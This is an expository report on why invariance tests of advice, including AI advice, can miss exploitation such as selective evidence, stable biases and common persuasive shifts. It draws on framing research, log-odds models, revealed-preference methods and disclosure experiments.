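# Exploitation of human judgment that leaves choices the same however they are presented

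## What an invariance test measures

An invariance test checks whether people's choices stay the same when the presentation of a decision changes but its content does not. Psychologists developed the method to study choice under risk. Researchers now also apply it to advice, including advice from AI systems, because wording can steer people. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) mentions some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive it than when they hear that 10 percent die.

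A frame is one of several wordings or layouts that carry the same information relevant to a decision. For example, a survival rate and the corresponding death rate are two frames for one fact. If people's choices change with the frame, something has gone wrong in how they choose. But stable choices don't show that nothing has gone wrong, because an adviser (the AI system or person whose advice is being examined) can exploit weak judgment and still leave people making the same choice under every frame.

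### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known failure of invariance. In the study, 152 students imagined an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose Program A.

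Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes stated as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Program D had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. 22 percent chose C. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so C is the same program as A, and D is the same as B. The change in wording lowered the share choosing the sure option by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

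Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. So saving 200 people for certain feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure program, while losing 400 for certain feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, later stated the principle that these answers violate: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They ranked it among the least disputed rules of rational choice. The rule only constrains how choices fit together, so someone who takes the sure program under both wordings satisfies it, as does someone who gambles under both. The disease problem has no ground truth, meaning no independently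 correct choice, because both programs save 200 people on average and how much risk to accept is up to the chooser.

A different problem from the 1981 paper does have a ground truth. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together, one between a sure gain and a gamble, the other between a sure loss and a gamble. The most popular pair, which 73 percent chose, amounts to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The least popular pair amounts to a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750. Because the least popular pair is $10 better whatever happens, the most popular pair is a dominated option, meaning it is worse in at least one respect and better in none. When the researchers showed 86 other people the two pairs in combined form, all of them chose the better one.

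But if someone had tested only two wordings of the side-by-side version, choices might have matched perfectly between them, with most people $10 worse off under both.

### Putting advice to the test

To test advice this way, researchers write versions with the same content, check that the content is the same, randomly assign people to versions, and compare the share of people who choose each option across versions. Any of these steps can go wrong.

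Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, offer a careful model for writing and checking paired wordings. They reduced each of 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights to a few fixed elements: the action, its benefit, its downside and the uncertain outcome. Templates turned these elements into paired wordings, such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding". Software confirmed that the two percentages in every pair added up to 100. Two reviewers read all the scenarios to confirm that both versions posed the same decision with the same facts, and that neither added alarming language. Scenarios that failed were revised and reviewed again.

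When the rewording is looser, whether two descriptions are equivalent is a matter of judgment. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate" and treated the facts as unchanged. Their automated quality scores agreed well with those of human judges, but a reader could fairly object that "harmful" is information, and that responding to it is not a mistake. Even in the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, and a person who takes it to mean "at least 200" faces a better program than Program C. By Tversky and Kahneman's own standard, two descriptions count as the same problem if the chooser, on reflection, would see them as the same. Researchers can ask participants about this after they choose.

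Versions written by a language model still need to be checked. According to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older models in the study changed the framing of the original text in about 15 percent of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 percent.

Randomly assigning people to a wording separates its effect from the effects of anything else that might differ. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, included a comparison with 198 students who were not randomly assigned. Every student first read about an outbreak and a reserve fund, both worded as gains, and then about a storm and a wildfire, both worded as losses. Among decisions that students made with little or no extra information, the share of safe choices differed by 19 percentage points between the gain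 and loss scenarios. That difference could come from the wording, the topics or the order, and Chandramouli and Gernand do not claim otherwise. For the language models, they wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, so that every topic appeared in both wordings. Another problem is that people who already know the disease problem may answer from memory. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), which moved classic framing problems into chatbot conversations, excluded people who had seen them before.

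A gap in choices between wordings that is not statistically significant does not show that choices were stable, because a small study can miss a large effect. Chandramouli and Gernand set a tolerance of 10 percentage points and accepted a gap as small only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval lay within that tolerance. Several gaps of 6 to 9 points were inconclusive with 120 runs per wording. When people's choices split about evenly, a study needs roughly 200 participants per wording to meet that standard, even if the observed gap is zero.

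Some answers change under any rewording, so a plain paraphrase gives a useful baseline. In Hwang and colleagues' tests of three small language models, wordings that stressed a particular value flipped 36 to 47 percent of decisions on average, compared with 18 to 22 percent for plain paraphrases. More vivid wordings flipped no more decisions than plain paraphrases did, but without the baseline those flips would have been mistaken for a framing effect.

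Rewording the question put to an adviser tests something different from rewording the advice a person receives. Zhang and colleagues reworded the questions put to seven language models, with no human choosers. The models' recommendations changed among "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4 percent of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent. In a smaller follow-up, the fairly easy step of putting the probability into a standard form cut the changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. A developer could therefore make a system's advice much more consistent across wordings without fixing anything else that is wrong with it.

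An invariance test is useful when ground truth is missing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity, after talking to an AI system, to another person or to nobody. There is no correct answer to check that decision against. Other decisions have an answer that arrives too late to be of use. Korean participants in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) built a retirement portfolio and could revise it after seeing an AI recommendation. Given identical information, one model tended to recommend risky products and another safer ones. Which model served a young saver better will depend on decades of returns, and even then luck will make it hard to tell. A researcher can run an invariance test on either decision within days, without judging how generous people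 should be or how much risk they should take.

### What counts as exploitation

From here on, "exploitation" means influence that works through a predictable weakness in a person's judgment and sets back that person's own aims, whether or not anyone intended it. A doctor who misreads a scan may do great harm, but this is honest error rather than exploitation because it doesn't rely on a flaw in the patient's thinking. Benign steering, such as a canteen putting fruit at eye level for diners who want to eat better, is not exploitation either, because it doesn't work against the diners' aims.

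The last clause of the definition is contested, though most of the debate is about the related term "manipulation". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes intent part of the concept, describing it as "deliberately subverting" honesty, transparency and autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes influence "in order to achieve a goal" without the target's full awareness, which at least presupposes a goal. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists intent as one of four axes, along with incentives, covertness and harm. But the philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulation can be unintentional, because manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person.

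The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute over intent with an algorithm that tries out variations of a web page and keeps whichever ones raise purchases. The algorithm may well settle on tricks that would count as manipulation if a person had picked them. For the purposes of this report, the buyer's loss is the same either way, and an adviser's intent cannot be inferred from choice data alone. The definition used here therefore does not require intent.

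Exploitation in this sense can pass an invariance test in at least three ways. One is selective evidence, which means choosing true facts that together mislead. For example, a letting agent tells a prospective tenant that a flat is sunny, newly rewired and five minutes from the station, but doesn't mention the damp. The tenant would sign whether the agent described the journey to the station in minutes or in metres, because both versions leave out the damp.

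Another way to exploit someone's judgment is to reinforce a stable bias, an error with the same direction and size under every frame. An amateur investor believes he can beat the market, and a broker who earns a fee on each trade praises his instincts. The investor trades too much whether the broker calls the fee "1 percent" or tells him he keeps "99 percent". Deference, the habit of following advice because of who gives it, with little regard for its quality, can work the same way. If a patient buys a useless supplement because her doctor sells it, the wording on the bottle hardly affects her choice.

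The remaining way is persuasion that works equally well under every frame. A warm and insistent salesman talks customers into an extended warranty that costs more than the repairs it is likely to cover. If he adds as many sales when the leaflet uses the word "protection" as when it uses "repair costs", his influence is a common shift, the part of an adviser's effect that is equally large under every frame. It drops out when a researcher subtracts the share of customers who buy under one leaflet from the share who buy under the other. A friend who talks customers out of the warranty with a sound calculation may also succeed equally under both leaflets, so a researcher cannot tell from a pass whether customers were exploited or given a good argument.

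### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say that advice moved someone too far, one needs a standard for how far it should have moved them. Bayes' rule supplies one. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false.

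Before the viewing, the tenant from the earlier example thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the flat is damp, which is odds of 1 to 3. In the hall she notices a musty smell. If 80 percent of damp flats smell musty and 20 percent of dry ones do, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The odds become 4 to 3, which is a probability of 4/7, or about 57 percent. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

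The likelihood ratio depends on how the evidence reached her as well as on what it describes. She came across the smell herself, but the list of three pleasant facts came from the agent, who can find three for any flat. She is therefore equally likely to hear such a list whether the flat is damp or dry, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds of damp should stay at 1 to 3, even if every item is true.

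## Why consistent choices can still be exploited choices

Odds can describe choices as well as beliefs. If 40 percent of customers buy an extended warranty, the odds of buying are 40 to 60. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, is zero when buyers and non-buyers are equally common, positive when most people buy, and negative when most people don't. Separate influences on a choice add up on this scale, so it is easy to see what an invariance test keeps and what it removes.

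### How the common shift drops out

Call the option that an adviser favours X. In the earlier example of the warranty salesman, X is buying the warranty, and the frames are a leaflet about "protection" and a leaflet about "repair costs". A simple model of the choice is:

log-odds of choosing X with the first leaflet = v + e + s

log-odds of choosing X with the second leaflet = v + e − s

Here v is the customer's leaning without any advice, and e is the shift the salesman causes in both frames. Frame sensitivity, s, is how far the wording pushes the customer towards X in one frame and away from it in the other. An invariance test compares the frames, in effect subtracting the second line from the first, which leaves 2s. The salesman's influence is in both lines, so it cancels, however large it is.

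Log-odds of L correspond to a share of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). Suppose that v = −0.4, so 40 percent of customers would buy the warranty if left alone, and that s = 0, so the wording makes no difference. A salesman with e = 1.2 raises the log-odds to 0.8, and 69 percent now buy with either leaflet. The gap between leaflets is still zero, although 29 more customers in every hundred are paying for a warranty. This result doesn't depend on using log-odds, because the shares match whenever the frame has no effect on anyone, whatever else is influencing the customers.

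If the salesman has more influence with one leaflet than with the other, the test detects only the difference. For example, if the shift is 1.5 with the "repair costs" leaflet and 0.9 with the "protection" leaflet, the test would detect the difference of 0.6 but not the 0.9 common to both.

### How strong influence can improve the score

The case above assumed customers who ignore wording. When wording does matter, an adviser can make the test result look better just by pushing harder. Take customers with no leaning either way (v = 0) and a frame sensitivity of 0.5:

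| Common shift e | Choose X, first frame | Choose X, second frame | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.5 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 10.7 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 92.4% | 4.7 |

The gaps are calculated from unrounded shares. Frame sensitivity is the same in every row, but the gap shrinks because shares cannot go above 100 percent. Once nearly everyone chooses X, the wording can sway few others.

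This matters for the pass marks researchers use. Chandramouli and Gernand required the whole confidence interval to fall within a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With 200 people per wording and the shares in the bottom row, the interval would run up to about 9 points, and the adviser would pass. The adviser in the top row, with no influence, would fail badly.

A researcher can avoid this distortion by comparing log-odds instead of percentages, since the difference in log-odds is 1.0 in all four rows. But estimates of that difference get noisier near the ceiling. With 200 people per wording, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4 in the top row and from just above 0 to almost 2 in the bottom row. Even a perfect estimate of s would give the researcher no information about e.

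The distortion in the percentage measure also makes good advisers appear to make people's choices less sound. Suppose almost nobody books a boiler inspection that about half of households need (v = −3, s = 0.5). The two wordings then produce bookings of 7.6 and 2.9 percent, a gap of 4.7 points. An adviser who explains the danger of a faulty boiler (e = 3) raises bookings to around half, but also widens the gap to 24.5 points.

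### What a group without advice adds

Randomly assigning some customers to read the leaflets without meeting the salesman would reveal the influence that the invariance test missed. Averaged over the two leaflets, the log-odds are v for these customers and v + e for those who met him, so the difference is his influence, e. In the first example, the rates are 69 percent with him and 40 percent without him, which gives e = 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

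A researcher can't tell from the comparison what e consists of. It is the sum of i, the shift that a full and fair account of the facts would have produced in the same customers, and x, everything else. If the machine breaks down more often than customers suppose and the salesman merely tells them so, i could be 1.2 and x zero. If he tells them nothing useful and wears them down, i is zero and x is 1.2. The facts might even count against the warranty, with i at −0.6 and x at 1.8. In all three cases, the salesman sells to 69 percent of customers under both leaflets. To tell the cases apart, the researcher needs some idea of i that doesn't come from the choices alone.

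A group that receives no advice can still make mistakes. An amateur investor who believes he can beat the market may trade too much whether or not his broker praises him. If the broker profits from this overconfidence without increasing it, e is zero and v includes the whole mistake.

Averages can also hide influence that runs in opposite directions. Suppose half the customers lean against the warranty (v = −1) and half lean towards it (v = 1), and an adviser agrees with each of them, pushing everyone one unit further the way they already leaned. Purchases fall from 27 to 12 percent in the first group and rise from 73 to 88 percent in the second. Overall sales stay at 50 percent, so comparing totals with the no-advice group would miss the adviser's influence. The researcher would have to measure people's leanings beforehand to detect it.

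### Reading preferences from consistent choosers

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. The method fails when choices depend on how the options are framed. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, propose to solve this by relying on people who choose the same way under every frame.

Their running example is a company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40 percent of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out. The company observes each customer under only one policy, so it can't tell which individuals are consistent, but it can work out how many there are. Those who give permission under the opt-in policy have gone against the default, and would presumably also give it if it were the default. That is 40 percent. By the same reasoning,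 the 35 percent who refuse under the opt-out policy would refuse under either. So 75 percent of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or about 53 percent, of these prefer to share their data. In general:

share of consistent choosers who prefer X = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

where Y₁ is the share choosing X under the frame that favours it and Y₀ is the share choosing X under the other frame.

The calculation needs four assumptions. Frame separability means that the frame does not affect which option people actually prefer. Frame exogeneity means that the frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose, which random assignment guarantees. The consistency principle is that anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option. Frame monotonicity means that the frame sways everyone it affects in the same direction.

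Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that switched from opt-in to automatic enrolment in its pension plan in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 percent under opt-in and 85.9 percent under automatic enrolment. The formula implies that 63.2 percent of employees were consistent and that 77.7 percent of these wanted to be in the plan. The four assumptions imply only that between 49.1 and 85.9 percent of the whole workforce wanted to enrol. If consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, pay, sex and race are also assumed to have similar preferences, the estimate is about 75 percent. Employees might have taken the default as advice from their employer, which would threaten frame separability. Goldin and Reck thought this unlikely, because employees who were not automatically enrolled did not shift their contributions to the default rate for those who were.

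Exploitation can leave three of the assumptions intact. The salesman doesn't change whether a leaflet's wording matters to what customers want, he doesn't interfere with random assignment, and he needn't make anyone respond backwards to a leaflet. But he does violate the consistency principle. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that this principle fails when a bias causes people to make the same mistake under every frame. Their example is present bias, an excessive preference for getting things now. Suppose a man can have $100 today or $120 next month. On his own long-term view, a month's wait reduces the value of money by 5 percent, so $120 next month is worth $114 to him and he should wait. But in the moment he discounts anything that isn't immediate by a further 20 percent, which reduces the $114 to about $91. He takes the $100 whichever option is the default, so someone who varied only the default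 would conclude that he prefers $100 now.

The earlier numbers show how misleading the formula's result can be. When the salesman sells to 69 percent of customers with both leaflets, nobody follows the frame, so everyone counts as consistent and the formula gives an estimate, with no margin of doubt, that exactly 69 percent want the warranty. In the example with frame-sensitive customers, the choices appear more trustworthy the harder the adviser pushes. When e is zero, 75.5 percent of people count as consistent, and half of them would be estimated to prefer X. At e = 3, 95.3 percent count as consistent, and 97 percent of them would be estimated to prefer X.

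An adviser who tailors the pitch to each customer may also break monotonicity, if wording that attracts one person repels another. Goldin and Reck prove that most people may then choose one option under both frames even though most of them prefer the other.

One part of Goldin and Reck's method can at least give a warning. It uses what they call a decision quality instrument, something that makes people more or less susceptible to a frame without changing what they prefer, such as time pressure or having to memorise a ten-digit number. Advice that shrinks the gap between frames could look like such an instrument, as if it had helped people choose more carefully. If it had, the people who newly choose X under the unfavourable frame would have to come from those who had stopped following the frame. In the table above, going from e = 0 to e = 3 raises the share choosing X under the unfavourable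 frame by 54.7 points but lowers the share who follow the frame by only 19.8 points. Their formula divides the first number by the second to find what fraction of the newly consistent people prefer X, which here gives an impossible 276 percent. So the advice must have done more than make people less susceptible to the frame, though a sound argument for X would produce the same warning.

Their remedy for a hidden bias is to vary its source as well as the frame. In the $100 example, this means also offering the man a choice between two future dates, where present bias doesn't affect his decision. For advice, a researcher would have to vary something about the adviser, because adding more leaflets would not reveal the bias.

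### Orderly valuations with an arbitrary starting point

Goldin and Reck assume that people have a preference for the method to recover. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people can give very orderly answers without having much of an underlying preference.

Researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. A random device determined which of the two answers would decide an actual sale, so both answers mattered. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For every product, students with above-median numbers offered at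 least 57 percent more than the rest. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one, so they had a clear idea of which product was worth more even though they had little idea what either was worth.

In a second experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant high-pitched noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Before naming a price, some considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents, some considered one of 50 cents, and the rest were given no figure. On average, the 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents, the 50-cent group for about 60, and the group given no figure for about 44. All of them had already heard the noise, so the difference can't be explained by their not knowing what it was like.

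Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If a suggested price falls inside the range, almost anything can determine whether they accept it, but afterwards they treat that decision as a precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary bottle of wine will also agree to pay $25 for a better one. Their later answers are consistent because they remember the first one, and would satisfy the usual tests of rational choice even if the first answer was close to random.

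Varying the social security number is itself an invariance test, and the students failed it badly, even though the digits carried no information about wine. So the method can expose an arbitrary anchor if a researcher thinks of varying it. But a car dealer who opens every conversation by mentioning £9,000 gives all his customers the same anchor. If the researcher varies only the wording of the advertisement, the effect of the £9,000 is part of the common shift. The account of remembered precedents also gives a reason not to show both wordings to the same person, who may repeat the first answer to be consistent.

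The first experiment was small and doesn't establish how large the effect would be for purchases people make often. Unfamiliar experiences may pose a more basic problem. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. In such cases v is not a settled preference, and a researcher can't tell whether advice set back anyone's aims by comparing advised with unadvised choices.

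### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished between coherence and correspondence, a distinction that covers all these examples. A person's judgments are coherent if they fit with one another and with the rules of logic and probability, and they have correspondence if they fit the facts. A customer who puts the chance of a breakdown at 30 percent and the chance of no breakdown at 70 percent is coherent, because the two add up to 100. But if only 5 percent of machines break down, her beliefs correspond poorly with the facts, and she will probably overpay for the warranty. Hammond argued that researchers reach different verdicts on human judgment partly because some test for coherence and others for correspondence.

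Invariance is a rule of coherence. The idea that it should protect people from exploitation comes largely from the "money pump" argument, which *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) examines in detail. Suppose a woman prefers lottery ticket A to ticket B but prices A at $3 and B at $5. She starts with $2 and buys B from a trader for $5, leaving her $3 in debt. The trader swaps her B for A, then buys A from her for $3. She now has no ticket and no money, and the trader can begin again.

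Consistent preferences stop a salesman from taking a woman's money by leading her through a circle of trades, but they don't stop him from persuading her that a $3 ticket is worth $5 and selling it to her. He can do this without her ever contradicting herself.

Arkes and colleagues go further and doubt that inconsistency harms people much in practice. In 107 articles on intransitive preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), they found no demonstration of anyone becoming a money pump. For framing, they searched for studies of invariance and checked the references of a large review and 237 later articles that cited it. They found only indirect signs of harm, from business school negotiation exercises where the number of deals could affect a student's grade. They also describe an experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren where traders exploited participants who priced and chose inconsistently,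 as in the lottery example. A third of choices were inconsistent at first, and fewer than 5 percent were after nine rounds.

People evidently learn from a contradiction when they can see that it costs them money. But this training penalizes only contradictions, so a participant who overvalued both tickets could become consistent and still overvalue them both.

In Arkes and colleagues' starkest example, someone who gives a 99 percent chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does is coherent. Someone who gives a 99.9 percent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 percent chance that it does not is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, but is far closer to the truth. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki acted on a belief like the first one and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

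They also cite a study of 125 academics, nearly all economists, who estimated the figures that matter in deciding whether to have a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The researchers checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. Consistency and accuracy had zero correlation, and the most consistent economist held the least accurate beliefs.

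The HIV example settles the logical point, since one coherent but badly mistaken person is enough to show that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. The claim that framing effects do little harm is weaker. It rests on a lack of studies, and Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show there is none. Their own paper also describes a framing effect that would matter greatly in a real trial. Legal professionals and law students read two realistic rape cases in which a DNA match was the evidence. Among the professionals, 45 percent found the defendant guilty when the statistics were given as conditional probabilities, compared with 32 percent when the same statistics were given as counts of people. An invariance test would be well worth running on an expert witness because it would catch this error, though it would miss a witness who overstated the evidence equally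 in both formats.

### When coherence does predict accuracy

Coherence may not guarantee accuracy, but defenders of invariance tests can reasonably reply that if coherent people are usually more accurate, passing the tests is still some evidence of good judgment. Several studies support this.

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed 58 students' answers to questions on 60 general-knowledge topics. For each topic, students gave the probability of several related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The first two probabilities should add up to the third. If a student answers 60, 30 and 70 percent, the nearest set of answers that obeys this rule is about 53, 23 and 77, and the distance between the two sets measures the student's incoherence. Collins and colleagues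 then averaged the students' answers, giving more weight to the more coherent students. At best, this reduced the average error by 21.4 percent compared with a simple average.

Weighting helped more when the related questions were far apart. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers even 60 questions later, while one who is guessing will have forgotten the earlier guess, so coherence is a sign of knowledge here. In a second task, participants had to work out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they were given. The correct answers followed from those statistics by Bayes' rule, so participants could reach them by reasoning coherently. Collins and colleagues found that weighting helped there too. They argue that some older studies found no link between coherence and accuracy because the studies were too small and scored coherence in a way that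 let opposite errors cancel out.

The most accurate forecasters also tend to do well on tests of coherence. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of participants in a series of world-event forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters matched or beat ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on coherence tasks such as updating probabilities by Bayes' rule and choosing which information to seek. However, the study tested whether people already known to be accurate were coherent, while an invariance test requires the reverse inference, from coherence to accuracy. The study also didn't test whether rewording a decision changed people's choices. Mellers and colleagues describe the link between coherence and accuracy in most earlier research as loose.

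A more specific reason not to apply these results to people who have taken advice is that coherence was informative in the general-knowledge study because people who didn't know the answer tended to contradict themselves. A student's coherence on other topics predicted accuracy on a new one much less well, so coherence was not a sign of generally good judgment. Collins and colleagues also note that coherence fails altogether as a sign of accuracy for overconfident people who are certain of a wrong answer and therefore coherent about it.

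An adviser can make many people's answers consistent but wrong. Customers who have no idea how often washing machines break down will give answers that don't fit together. Once a salesman has told them all that one machine in three fails within two years, they can give the same figure however the questions are worded and however far apart they are. If the true rate is one in twenty, a researcher who weights their answers by coherence will give the most weight to the customers who believed the salesman most firmly.

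## Comparing the evidence shown with the evidence available

An evidence audit compares the evidence an adviser showed with the evidence available, to find out what the adviser left out. Researchers need this comparison because an adviser who relies on selective evidence makes no false claims, so checking each claim turns up nothing. By contrast, anyone with the repair records can catch the salesman who falsely tells customers that one washing machine in three fails.

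### Ten studies of a supplement

Suppose ten independent and equally good studies have tested whether a supplement relieves joint pain. Five found that it does and five found that it doesn't. Each study has a two-in-three chance of a favourable result if the supplement works, and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. A favourable result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the supplement, and an unfavourable result a ratio of 2 against it. A woman with sore knees starts out 50 percent sure that the supplement works, which is odds of 1 to 1.

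Her adviser shows her four of the favourable studies. If she takes them at face value, she doubles her odds four times, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94 percent sure. Treating evidence as if nobody had chosen it is a mistake called selection neglect.

Now suppose she knows that ten studies exist and that this adviser shows four favourable ones whenever it can. From these four, she learns only that at least four of the ten were favourable. That would happen 98.0 percent of the time if the supplement works and 44.1 percent of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 98.0/44.1, or about 2.2, so her belief should rise to 69 percent. If she reads all ten studies, the five favourable and five adverse results cancel out, and she stays at 50 percent.

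Her estimate of 69 percent is reasonable given what she knows. If half of all supplements work, about 69 percent of those for which this adviser shows four favourable studies will work. Her scepticism corrects for the adviser's habit, but she still doesn't know what the other six studies found, so her estimate is 19 points higher than it would be if she had seen the full record.

Her correction also depends on knowing how many studies there are. If there are twenty, even a useless supplement would have at least four favourable results 94 percent of the time, so her confidence that the supplement works should move only to 52 percent. If there are only four, she has seen them all, and 94 percent confidence would be right. A reader who doesn't know how many studies exist can't tell which level of confidence is right.

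Whether the adviser reports that seven in ten patients improved or that three in ten did not, the woman sees the same four studies. If she buys whenever she is more than 60 percent sure, she buys under both wordings, even if she allows for the selection, but she would not buy after reading all ten studies.

An audit can measure how much the adviser's selection misleads people by randomly assigning some to see the adviser's four studies and others to see the full record. The second group provides an estimate of i, the shift that a full and fair account would have produced, which the comparison with unadvised customers did not provide. Here i is zero, so when a reader who neglects selection moves from log-odds of 0 to log-odds of 2.8, the whole shift is x, the part that a fair account doesn't explain. A third group could see the same four studies with a note that the adviser picked them from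 ten. If the note makes no difference, readers are neglecting selection. People may also misjudge the full set of ten studies, so it is worth comparing the full-record group's judgments with the calculated answer where there is one.

Lack of space does not excuse the adviser's selection, because two favourable and two adverse studies take up as much room as four favourable ones. The mixed set would have left even the most trusting reader at 50 percent.

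An adviser can pass this audit and still exploit people. A salesman can show a customer all ten studies and then pressure him until he gives in. A doctor can make every study available to patients who buy whatever she recommends without looking at the evidence.

### Why scepticism should force disclosure

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how sceptical readers could, in theory, force a self-interested adviser to reveal unfavourable evidence. Suppose the adviser may show as many studies as it likes, and the woman knows that there are ten. She assumes that any study she hasn't seen is adverse. If the adviser shows four favourable studies, she counts the other six against the supplement, and her odds fall to 16/64, or 20 percent. The adviser does better by adding the fifth favourable study, which brings her to 50 percent, the same as if she had seen all ten. Hiding the other five gains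 it nothing, because she already assumes they are adverse.

In what economists call unravelling, the cleanest restaurant in town posts its hygiene score, and the next cleanest then posts its own so that customers don't mistake it for a dirtier one. This continues until only the dirtiest restaurant has a reason to withhold its score.

The argument holds only if the reader knows how much evidence exists and assumes the worst about whatever is missing, and if the adviser can show everything and prove that it is genuine. These conditions often fail. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier field studies in which restaurants withheld hygiene grades and food makers withheld nutritional information more often than the theory predicts. It also cites a laboratory experiment in which people were not suspicious enough when information was withheld,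 so those who hid bad news benefited.

Another laboratory experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, varied whether senders could disclose one attribute or two. When they could disclose two, senders revealed more unfavourable information because they expected readers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one. Readers did not become more suspicious. Unravelling worked a little better here because senders overestimated readers' suspicion, so the protection it gave readers is fragile.

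A deeper problem is that a newspaper article or a spoken answer has room for only a few of the available facts, so even an honest adviser leaves most of them out. A reader who assumed the worst about everything missing would distrust honest advisers too.

### An experiment on selection and concealment

Farina and colleagues distinguished two ways of keeping evidence from a reader. An adviser can conceal evidence by showing less than it has room for, or select evidence by filling all the room with the most favourable items. To compare the two methods, the researchers had 414 students play a game with urns and lettered balls.

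In each round the urn was red or yellow with equal probability. A ball from the red urn had a 45 percent chance of carrying the letter A and a 10 percent chance of carrying a D. For the yellow urn these chances were reversed, with the chances for B and C in between. One student, the sender, saw the urn's colour and every ball drawn from it, and could show another student, the receiver, at most one ball in some sessions and at most three in others. Senders could not fake a ball. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Accurate answers improved the receiver's chance of a prize, while the sender earned more the higher the answer was.

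Both players knew how many balls the sender had to choose from. In some sessions the sender had exactly as many balls as they could show, and in others they had 10 or 50. Students played 30 rounds with changing partners and saw the full outcome after each one. The analysis used the last 15 rounds, after students had had time to learn.

When senders could show every ball, they used only about two thirds of their allowance. The theory predicted at least 73 percent, so unravelling was incomplete. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they used 95 to 100 percent, because they could fill the allowance with good balls and no longer needed to conceal anything. On a scale from 1 for a D to 4 for an A, balls picked at random would average 2.5. When senders could show three balls, the ones they showed averaged 3.2 if they chose from 10 and 3.5 if they chose from 50.

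Receivers allowed for some of this. When they saw a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64 percent if the sender had picked it from fifty. But a yellow urn produces at least one A in fifty draws more than 99 percent of the time, so if every sender had shown an A whenever possible, the right answer would have been about 50 percent. Some senders didn't, which left an A slightly informative. Even so, Farina and colleagues calculate that receivers' answers in these sessions were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

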